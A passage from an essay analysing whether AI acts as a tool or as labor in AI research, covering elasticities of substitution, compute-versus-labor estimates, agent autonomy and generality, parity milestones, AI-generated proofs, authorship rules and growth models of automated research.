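Estimates differ on how large a gain in labor it would take to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Anthropic has estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about fortyfold if that gain is fourfold. If Redwood Research is right, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll would already nearly double the company's pace of progress.

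Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This could be consistent with the October finding, since a company can release models more often while its capability index rises at the same rate, and AI may have contributed more in the weeks after the measurement. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the trend showed no significant speed-up.

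## How easily can AI stand in for researchers?

The number of researchers a lab would replace if AI became cheaper depends on an elasticity of substitution, so even a perfect measure of coverage would not be enough to predict it. Forecasts of AI research use three different elasticities, often without specifying which.

### Three elasticities

The elasticity between tasks, the σ in Tadepalli's formula, describes whether more of one kind of research work can make up for a shortage of another, as when a lab with few good hypotheses tests each one more thoroughly. The elasticity between AI and researchers describes how a lab changes its mix of the two when AI gets cheaper. The elasticity between experiments and labor describes whether more thought, by people or AI, can make up for having less computing power to run experiments.

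If "labor" means that cheaper AI lowers the demand for researchers, then we need the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers to decide whether AI is a tool or labor. The elasticity between experiments and labor can't replace it. Suppose agents matched researchers at everything, in a lab with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and no way to do without it. The scarce computing power would keep additional researchers or agents from raising the lab's output, but it wouldn't stop the lab from replacing its researchers with agents.

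In Tadepalli's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is also the elasticity between AI and researchers, but only until the share of tasks AI can do reaches a threshold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 10 researcher equivalents of AI per person, that threshold is 91%. AI and researchers are complements below it and become perfect substitutes above it, because AI then acts like extra staff. A lab could cross the threshold because its agents had learned a few more tasks, even if the elasticity between tasks stayed the same.

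### Computing power and research labor

The only estimates that use data from AI companies are for experiments and labor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. For each, they compare the price of computing with employees' pay and look at how much computing the company used per employee.

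The data are rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. The pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

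Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor contradict each other. The elasticity is 2.58 when computing power is the input, which makes computing and labor strong substitutes. It is −0.10 when the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

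The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose the largest models also take 100 times as much computing to train, and experiments have to grow with them. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments, even though an experiment now costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's pay, which implies an elasticity of zero.

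Which answer is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If small experiments stay as informative when the largest models grow, raw computing power is the better measure. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, the number of large experiments is the better measure. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have better data for raw computing power, but point out that adding the scale of training to that model changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the model were right.

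The estimate for large experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu set computing for experiments at a fixed share of computing for training, so the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the share has changed a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, not the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assume, though the two sources may draw the line between experiments and training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate if the true ratio were constant, but when figures for one company in one year differ this much, it is hard to be confident that the ratio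 was constant for four companies over a decade.

The finding that computing and labor are substitutes is also weaker than it looks. When the price of computing is calculated another way, the elasticity of substitution falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to say whether the two are substitutes or complements. When only the years since 2020 are included, the elasticity is 1.49, but the margin of error includes values well below 1.

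In both estimates, "labor" means people, not AI agents, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of these companies' research work before 2025.

### Values borrowed from the wider economy

Models of AI-driven growth need a value for the elasticity between tasks. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so modelers assume one. Tadepalli lists 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67 as examples and uses 0.61, which comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. Epoch AI took a value near the middle of the range from a 2019 study, which put the long-run elasticity for whole economies between 0.45 and 0.87.

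Those estimates are only loosely relevant to AI research. They measure how easily capital replaces labor, which differs from the elasticity between tasks. They also average over the whole economy, including farming and retail, and there is no particular reason to expect the tasks of training a language model to depend on each other to the same degree.

The choice of elasticity matters a lot if AI labor becomes abundant. At 90% coverage, the speed-up ceiling is 100 with an elasticity of 0.5, about 370 with 0.61 and about 1,000 with 0.67. Over the full range of elasticities that Epoch AI started from, the ceiling runs from 66 to about 49 million, which is high enough to be hardly a limit at all.

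All of these values are below 1, partly by design. Users of *GATE* can change the elasticity, but only up to 0.83, so that tasks always remain complements. Such a model assumes that human work will stay scarce and valuable as AI improves, so its forecasts are not evidence that this will happen.

### When agents run out of easy improvements

In the task models, research offers a fresh supply of the same tasks every year. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that each possible improvement to an algorithm is like an apple on a tree, which someone can pick only once. People can reach all the apples. Agents can reach only the low ones, but pick them faster for the same money. The share of apples left on the tree is

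λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach (not the exponent for duplicated work in Tadepalli's model), x_H and x_A are spending on researchers and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. Both kinds of spending reduce the number of low apples, but only spending on researchers reduces the number of high ones.

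Suppose a training algorithm has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 60 of them. Every $10,000 spent on agents finds half of the remaining improvements that agents can find. Every $100,000 spent on researchers finds half of all the remaining improvements.

| Spending on agents | Improvements found | Researcher time that would find as many |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30 | $51,000 |
| $20,000 | 45 | $86,000 |
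| $30,000 | 52.5 | $107,000 |
| Unlimited | 60 | $132,000 |

The first $10,000 of agent work does as much as $51,000 of researcher time, but the next $10,000 adds only $35,000 worth. So if one agent does as much as one researcher, two agents do less than two researchers. No number of agents can do more than $132,000 worth of researcher time, because there are 40 improvements they cannot make.

How well agents replace researchers also changes as the agents work. At the start, an extra dollar of agent work yields as much progress as $6 of researcher time. After about $37,500 of agent work, only four or five of the 60 easy improvements are left, and an extra dollar yields the same progress from either. Cunningham and Shetty show that the lab should switch to researchers at this point. If it kept using agents until it had spent $60,000 on them, an extra dollar of agent work would yield only as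 much progress as 23 cents of researcher time. Someone measuring substitutability would therefore conclude that agents easily replace researchers if the algorithm were untouched, but that they don't if agents had already found most of the easy improvements.

A stronger agent restarts the process. If a new model that can find 20 of the 40 hard improvements becomes available at the switching point, a dollar of agent work is again worth $5.50 of researcher time.

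Cunningham and Shetty argue that agents of this kind fit neither of the standard ways to model AI research. In some models, AI makes researchers faster, usually by automating some of their tasks. In others, AI can already do everything researchers do, and only the cost of computing limits how many artificial researchers a lab can run. These two roles roughly match what people mean by "tool" and "labor". But the agents in the apple-picking model don't make researchers faster, because $100,000 of researcher time finds half of what is left with or without them. They also can't fully replace researchers, because no number of agents can reach the high apples.

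Some evidence from early 2026 is consistent with this. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. Muon, a new training method that people devised, cut the time by 21%, while two of the improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but did not consider the work groundbreaking research.

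Cunningham and Shetty's very loose estimate of how much professional work agents could replace on such problems, as of March 2026, is about a week in one passage and around a month in another. Agents have improved a lot since then. The agents that outdid two researchers on Anthropic's safety problem also seem to have found most of the possible improvements, although the problem's clear score probably helped them.

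The claim that agents don't speed researchers up depends on the model's assumption that researchers come across easy and hard improvements alike and can't choose to look only for the hard ones. If they could leave the easy ones to agents, they would have more time for the hard ones, and agents would make them more productive, much as in Tadepalli's model. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, but are unsure how much difference this would make.

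They also leave out the possibility that a person's discovery creates new easy improvements. For instance, a new model architecture gives agents new details to tune. Researchers' work would then make agents more valuable, so researchers and agents could be complements even though agents need no help with any single improvement.

### How a company could measure substitution

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to get better estimates. A company could measure the elasticity between experiments and labor by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of staff would be cheaper, but the result would apply to researchers only if an agent's work can stand in for theirs, which is what people disagree about when they argue over whether AI is a tool or a form of labor.

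The cheapest method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. Suppose the two inputs matter equally and progress doubles when both double. Doubling only the researchers would then increase progress by 33% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, 41% if it is 1, and 46% if it is 2. Few managers could give answers precise enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times as many researchers, progress would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as fast. Those differences are easier to distinguish, though managers would find such a large increase harder to imagine.

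The most useful item on the economists' wish list for estimating the elasticity between AI and researchers is data on the returns to spending on agents alone, people alone, and people working with agents. A company could give similar projects equal budgets, divide the money differently in each, and compare the results. If Cunningham and Shetty are right, it would have to repeat the comparison at several stages of a project, because the answer would change as agents used up the easy improvements.

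Spending records would also help, because if AI gets cheaper and still takes a growing share of a lab's research budget, AI and researchers are probably substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. The nearest figure is from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But agents also became able to do more tasks during those months, which could raise their share of spending even if the elasticity of substitution were below 1.

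Two of the economists write in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link in their model is how much an improvement in AI speeds up algorithmic progress. They add that the labs have published useful data this year but could release much more.

### Has cheaper AI changed the demand for researchers?

Even without the elasticities, hiring looks like evidence that AI complements researchers, because the leading labs hired quickly while AI became much cheaper. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

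But the labs' budgets were growing too, as investors put in more money and revenue rose. Suppose a lab's budget triples while cheaper AI cuts the researchers' share from a half to a third. At the same pay, the lab will employ twice as many researchers, even though AI has replaced some of the people it would otherwise have hired. To find AI's effect on hiring, we would need to know how many researchers the labs would have hired with the same money if AI had not become cheaper.

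Total staff also includes people in sales and operations. Tadepalli puts growth in research and engineering staff at only about 23% a year, though this covers the whole sector, not just the leading labs. The figures for the leading labs end in 2025, before agents did much of the research work there. Anthropic's more recent shift away from junior technical hires could be an early sign of substitution, but it concerns one company and one group of workers.

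Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction from an expert in the subject typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices had success confirmed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are "not substituting for domain expertise".

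This suggests that expertise and agents work well together, but whether labs will want more experts also depends on how much more research they decide to do. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a lab might decide it needs fewer top experts. Coding skill seems to matter less than it did. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, which suggests that the agent was substituting for much of a software worker's training.

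The measure of expertise also has problems. Claude rated each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person. A session that went well for other reasons might therefore make someone look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions that had similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but could not see whether anyone later used the results.

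The difficulty of checking results probably matters too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where results are easy to verify, as in making models run faster, than where they are hard to verify, as in designing new architectures. The Claude Code study provides little evidence about work that people barely supervise, because it excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, where agents are most likely to be replacing people.

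## Does autonomy or generality make AI a form of labor?

People who think AI differs in kind from earlier tools can point to two properties besides coverage, autonomy and generality. Autonomy means that AI carries on without a person operating it. An agent that works through the night unattended seems more like an employee than a calculator does, even if it covers only a few research tasks. Generality means that AI can move to whatever work needs doing. An agent that can debug code in the morning and analyze data in the afternoon also seems more like an employee. A newly hired researcher has much more of both properties than a sequencing machine does.

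### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

An economic model gives the clearest reason to think autonomy matters. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe firms in which "workers" do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". A person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, the share of problems that person can solve alone. Each request for help costs the solver a fraction h of the time a worker spends on one piece of work, whether or not the solver knows the answer. If the workers have knowledge z, one solver can help this many of them:

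n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If h is 0.25 and the workers can solve 60% of problems on their own, one solver can help ten workers. If the solver knows the answer to 90% of problems, the eleven people together solve nine problems in the time they would take to solve 6.9 working separately.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the work themselves or advise people, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant, so there are more agents than people can work with, and the remaining autonomous agents work alone.

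Suppose an AI agent can solve 60% of problems. An autonomous agent working alone solves 0.6 problems on average, so competition sets its price at the value of 0.6 problems. An expert who can solve 90% of problems can use ten agents as workers. Together they solve nine problems, and the agents cost the value of six, so the expert keeps the value of three, compared with 0.9 from working alone. A novice who can solve 20% of problems can use an agent as an adviser and solve 60%. The advice takes a fifth of the agent's time and costs 0.12, so the novice keeps 0.48.

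If the agents can only advise, the spare ones have no other use, so their price should fall to zero. The novice then keeps the full 0.6. The expert can no longer run agents as workers and has to compete with free advice.

In general, Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. If autonomous agents are only as capable as ordinary workers, the least knowledgeable people end up worse off because they face competition from the agents and the best solvers leave to run agents. If the agents are as capable as solvers, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain, while those who were barely good enough to be solvers return to routine work.

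So two labs could use equally knowledgeable AI and see opposite effects on their junior and senior researchers, only because one lab's AI can work alone. Autonomy also affects how much AI a lab can use, because once every researcher has an AI adviser, more non-autonomous AI adds nothing, while each extra autonomous agent solves another 0.6 problems. This is probably the best argument for calling autonomous AI labor, since the number of users limits what a tool can do.

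But the difference in the model can also be described as one of coverage. An agent that can only advise does one task, while an autonomous agent does that task and the routine work too. Ide and Talamàs expect most real AI to fall between the two extremes. Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, can review documents but can't argue a case in court. Ide and Talamàs suggest judging AI's autonomy by how many formerly human tasks it can handle by itself, which is close to measuring its coverage.

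### Interns and researchers

In this model, nobody decides what to work on, because opportunities arrive on their own. OpenAI's goals for automating research depend on who makes that decision. OpenAI defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached this goal.

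OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced both goals in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes his names for them, "an intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher".

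The automated intern can do the work itself, so it has some of the autonomy Ide and Talamàs describe, but people still choose what to research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares it to "a parallel execution layer around human researchers".

The automated researcher wouldn't be fully independent either, because OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision. Most human researchers have supervisors too. The titles "intern" and "researcher" seem to describe how large a decision the system can make before a person reviews it. An intern might decide how to fix a bug, while a researcher might decide which question to study, and many decisions fall between these in size.

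### Working without help

If autonomy means finishing a task alone, calculators and compilers are autonomous, since a calculator needs no help after the last keystroke and a compiler needs none while it translates a program. AI agents can finish much larger tasks, but people still step in during many of the longer ones.

It is hard to say how little human intervention would count as none. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving agents two huge software engineering (SWE) projects in early 2026. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. Two hours is less than half a percent of three months of a person's working time. But Greenblatt also had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going. Greenblatt expected that giving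 them 15 minutes of tips every day or so would help a lot.

In an eight-hour day, one person can look after 32 agents if each needs 15 minutes of attention, or 96 if each needs five. This limit keeps rising as agents need less attention, and disappears only when they need none. The speed-up ceiling likewise rises with coverage and disappears only at 100%.

One reply is that autonomy should be judged over a whole research program, not a single task. After each sum, a calculator does nothing until someone presses another key. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that if all farm workers stopped working, tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could keep a sector going without people, however slowly.

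This threshold separates calculators and compilers from a self-sufficient research workforce, but reaching it may change very little in practice. A lab whose agents could make progress alone at 1% of the normal pace would still want its researchers almost as much as a lab whose agents would stop without them. In April 2026, Cotra thought that agents left alone with AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but wasn't sure. Nobody is likely to notice when agents become adequate, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

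### Moving to the bottleneck

Generality suggests a different contrast, in which a tool is limited to its task while labor moves to whatever has become scarce. Compilers couldn't draw flow charts, and sequencing machines couldn't find protein structures, so people moved to that work. People also take on new tasks, such as monitoring AI agents. An AI system that could move to the same tasks would compete with people for those too.

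This ability would change coverage over time. Suppose three AI systems each cover half of research today, and new tasks replace 10% of research hours every year. The first system can't do any of the new tasks. The second can do half of them. The third is equally good at new and old tasks, and each year it also learns to do a fifth of the work it couldn't do before.

| AI system | Coverage now | After 5 years | After 10 years | Speed-up ceiling after 10 years (σ = 0.5) |
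|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't do new tasks | 50% | 30% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Does half of the new tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| Also learns a fifth of the remaining work each year | 50% | 84% | 95% | About 350 |

The rates are invented, but they show why a single measurement of coverage can mislead. All three systems would raise the limit on research output to the same level today and would differ only later. Earlier tools may have been like the first system, and AI may be like the third.

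Ide and Talamàs give a reason to expect AI to be more general than earlier software, which could do only work that someone could write down as rules. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully explain. They also cite evidence that general-purpose models often beat specialized ones. For example, ChatGPT did better on various finance tasks than BloombergGPT, a model trained specifically on financial data. But learning from examples doesn't guarantee generality, since AlphaFold2 also learned from examples and is a narrow tool.

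Generality also comes in degrees. A 1950s computer could calculate both payrolls and missile trajectories, but someone had to write a program for each job. An agent may need only a paragraph of instructions, so switching it to a new task takes much less work. People aren't completely general either. Someone who has only written code may need years to learn to design good experiments.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a bottleneck is the work AI can't do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that agents could handle tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check and the work needed no new ideas. But agents had much worse judgment in many fields, and it was improving more slowly. Similarly, agents that have used up the easy improvements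 to an algorithm can't simply switch to the hard ones.

AI agents therefore seem much more mobile than a compiler but less so than a good researcher. They move easily between tasks whose results can be checked quickly, and less easily to the tasks where labs most need help. That could change quickly, because agents have improved a lot since Greenblatt's estimate.

### Neither capital nor labor

A completely autonomous and general AI system would fit the usual economic categories badly. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re* that the words "labor" and "capital" combine a superficial difference, whether something is a flesh-and-blood human, with assumptions that such AI would break. Byrnes means AI that could found companies, do research and learn new skills on its own, and notes that it did not yet exist.

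We usually assume that workers can find useful things to do but take about twenty years to raise and train, while factories can produce machines in large numbers but someone has to find a use for them. The AI that Byrnes describes would find its own work, as people do, and companies could produce more of it by making more chips.

AI already differs from ordinary labor in some of these ways. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computing power allows, while an expert can be in only one place at a time. Ide and Talamàs therefore argue that adding AI agents is fundamentally different from adding people, even though each agent in their model is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge.

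Cotra compares the roughly tenfold gain in research labor that AI may have given Anthropic to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher becoming a team of ten. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched the gain by hiring any number of people, because large teams spend so much time coordinating. If Cotra is right, calling AI labor could lead people to underestimate it by making them think of extra staff.

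Economists can reply that their concepts still apply, even if some of their habits need to change. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same job. If $20 of computing could replace an hour of a researcher's work, the researcher's wage would end up near $20 an hour, however rich the economy became. Labor's share of total income would approach zero.

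In Restrepo's model, people own computing as they own other capital, but its contribution to output is added to that of human labor. Restrepo can therefore analyze fully general AI without deciding whether it is capital or labor. This weakens Byrnes's case against the concepts but supports the warning about habits, because an economist who expected AI to raise wages as earlier machines did would be wrong in this model. The model assumes complete generality, though, so it is less useful for understanding AI that can do most but not all research tasks.

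### Would a lab rather lose its researchers or its AI?

Cotra suggests a test that avoids these categories. If an AI company had to give up either all its human researchers or all its AI, "parity" is the point at which losing the AI would slow progress more. Greenblatt defines it slightly differently, as the point at which the company would be better off firing all the humans working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020.

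Parity is a weaker condition than full automation, because people can still be better than AI at important tasks when a lab reaches parity. Cotra calls the stage beyond parity "supremacy", where removing people would speed up the work. Chess has already reached that stage, since a human partner only slows a chess program down.

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. Cotra guesses that crop yields would fall by well over 90% without farm machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. Since each loss is measured from the same starting point, the parity test compares what people could do alone with what AI could do alone. By this standard, calculators and compilers are clearly tools, because they would produce nothing on their own.

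But a lab could reach parity without any improvement in what its AI can do. Suppose it has 100 researchers and an AI that matches people at half of all research tasks but is only 1% as productive as people at the other half. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table gives the lab's research capacity, measured in researchers working without AI, before and after it doubles its computing power.

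| AI researcher equivalents | Capacity with both | AI alone | Researchers alone | Loss without researchers | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 397 | 66 | 100 | 83% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 463 | 132 | 100 | 71% | 78% |

Before the change, the lab would rather keep its researchers than its AI, and afterwards it would rather keep the AI, even though the AI is no better at any task and total capacity has risen by only 17%. Laying off half of the researchers would also have reversed the lab's preference. So parity depends on how many people and chips a lab has, as well as on what its AI can do.

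The answer may also depend on how long the lab has to manage without its researchers or its AI. For the first few days without researchers, agents might continue work that people had already planned, but over several years they would need to choose good directions themselves. If the lab lost its AI instead, people would work badly at first and then improve as they relearned old skills.

Forecasts of when labs will reach parity have changed quickly. In spring 2026, Cotra's median forecast for AI research was early 2030 and Greenblatt's was early 2031. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which is when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November they all expected this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They had shortened their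 forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### When AI has the main ideas

AI is hard to call a tool in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because it now supplies ideas that used to come from experts. One example involves minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total weight. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published an algorithm for finding them whose running time was almost proportional to the number of possible connections. Computer scientists already had an algorithm with fully proportional running time, but it relied on random choices, and for decades nobody could find one that didn't.

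In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes their account of how they found it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified them.

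In most of the earlier examples, people had the ideas and machines did the routine work. Here a general-purpose model, not one built for this problem, had the ideas, and people did work that a professor might have given to a student. If the model still counts as a tool, then a tool can do the most creative part of research.

Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to approximate solutions, with a version that a computer can check. The AI could still be called a tool because someone had to start the work and judge the result. But choosing the problem probably took little effort, since it was already famous, and machines can do some of the checking.

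Clarifying a proof may be harder to hand over to AI, depending on what mathematics is for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. If they mean human understanding, a mathematics department without people would produce nothing of value, however many theorems its AI proved. The same department might do very well if the goal is a supply of correct proofs. The parity test would therefore give opposite answers for the same AI, depending on what counts as output.

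### Who answers for the work

Patent offices and journals have had to make the distinction anyway, mostly by asking whether a person can take responsibility for the work. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor. Inventors normally have to swear that they believe the invention is theirs, and the court had no evidence that an AI system could form beliefs. In guidance from November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office compared AI to laboratory equipment.

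Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who forms a definite idea of the complete invention. A technician who only builds or tests it under instruction is doing labor but is not an inventor, so the test for inventorship does not separate labor from tools. If AI came up with the whole idea for a new drug and people only confirmed that it worked, the drug might have no legal inventor.

Authorship rules depend more directly on responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals not to list chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Mathematicians haven't agreed on a rule. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists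 Claude as the author.

Classifying AI by who is responsible for the work gives a clear answer in most cases, but that answer doesn't depend on how much of the work AI did. An AI system could do everything in a project except take responsibility for it and still count as a tool. Rules that hold people responsible can still affect the pace of research by creating a task that only people may do. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI for its 2027 edition but requires a video of an author explaining the work. If it takes a week to understand an AI-generated proof well enough to explain it, one person can take responsibility for about 50 proofs a year, however many AI can produce.

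## Is there a point at which automation changes the growth of research?

A rule that only people may take responsibility for results would keep at least one research task human, however capable AI became. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, one such task can be enough to tie the long-run growth of research to the number of people doing it. AI might therefore differ from earlier tools if it automated research fully. It might also differ through feedback, because AI can improve the AI that does the research.

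### What full automation changes

Models of automated research mostly use some version of this equation for the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δR^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research capacity and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ is again below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. In the simplest case, β and λ are both 1, so each unit of research capacity adds the same amount of technology every year.

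Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines cover half of all research tasks. Machines are so plentiful that research has reached its ceiling, four times what people could do alone. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, so does research capacity, and in the long run so does technology. Now machines take over another tenth of all tasks, which raises the ceiling from 4 to 6.25. Research speeds up at once, but technology's growth gradually returns to 2% a year, leaving technology 56% more advanced than it would have been.

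Growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over tasks. If they take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by an extra 2% a year and technology grows at a steady 4% a year, twice as fast as it otherwise would.

When machines can do every task, research no longer needs people. Better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy can build more machines, and the machines do more research. If β is 1, technology can keep growing with a constant population. If β is below 1, growth accelerates until technology becomes infinite on a particular date. In practice, the model stops applying and something it leaves out limits growth. If β is above 1, growth slows even with every task automated.

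Full automation changes the growth of research qualitatively, but it produces an explosion only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and say that AI may solve the problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Some essential inputs may also improve slowly whether people or AI work on them. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, for example, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations.

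They also find that growth can explode without full automation if σ is exactly 1. For example, when machines do half of the tasks in research and half in the rest of the economy, and β is 0.5, growth explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. The published proof contains an error. Philip Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, according to a note on Charles Jones's copy of the chapter.

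### Decades of automation without a break

Automation has already advanced far without visibly changing economic growth. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people had done in the past. ChatGPT then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, about every ten years. On average, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

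Jones and Tonetti combine these rates with official data on productivity and on how income divides between capital and labor. They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in research and production. If machines keep improving at the historical rate, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

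In May 2026, Jones presented a revised version of the fast scenario, in which growth starts at 4.7% and later reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says the 13% is for 2040, and argues that growth will be at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Growth accelerates slowly in these simulations because Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are strong complements, with a σ of 0.3. As machines improve, the tasks they do get cheaper and make up a smaller share of total spending, so further improvements add less to output until machines take over new tasks. If AI became infinitely productive at half of the work people are paid for, which accounts for about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

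In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not the economy eventually automates every task. They compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one that leaves 3% of tasks to people forever and one in which the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first economy and falls in the second.

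This is evidence against a sudden jump when machines take over the last task, at least for the economy as a whole. AI research could be different, because its tasks are mostly done on computers and AI may take them over much faster than 1.7% a year.

### AI that improves AI

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest feedback loop. Once AI does all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find even better algorithms.

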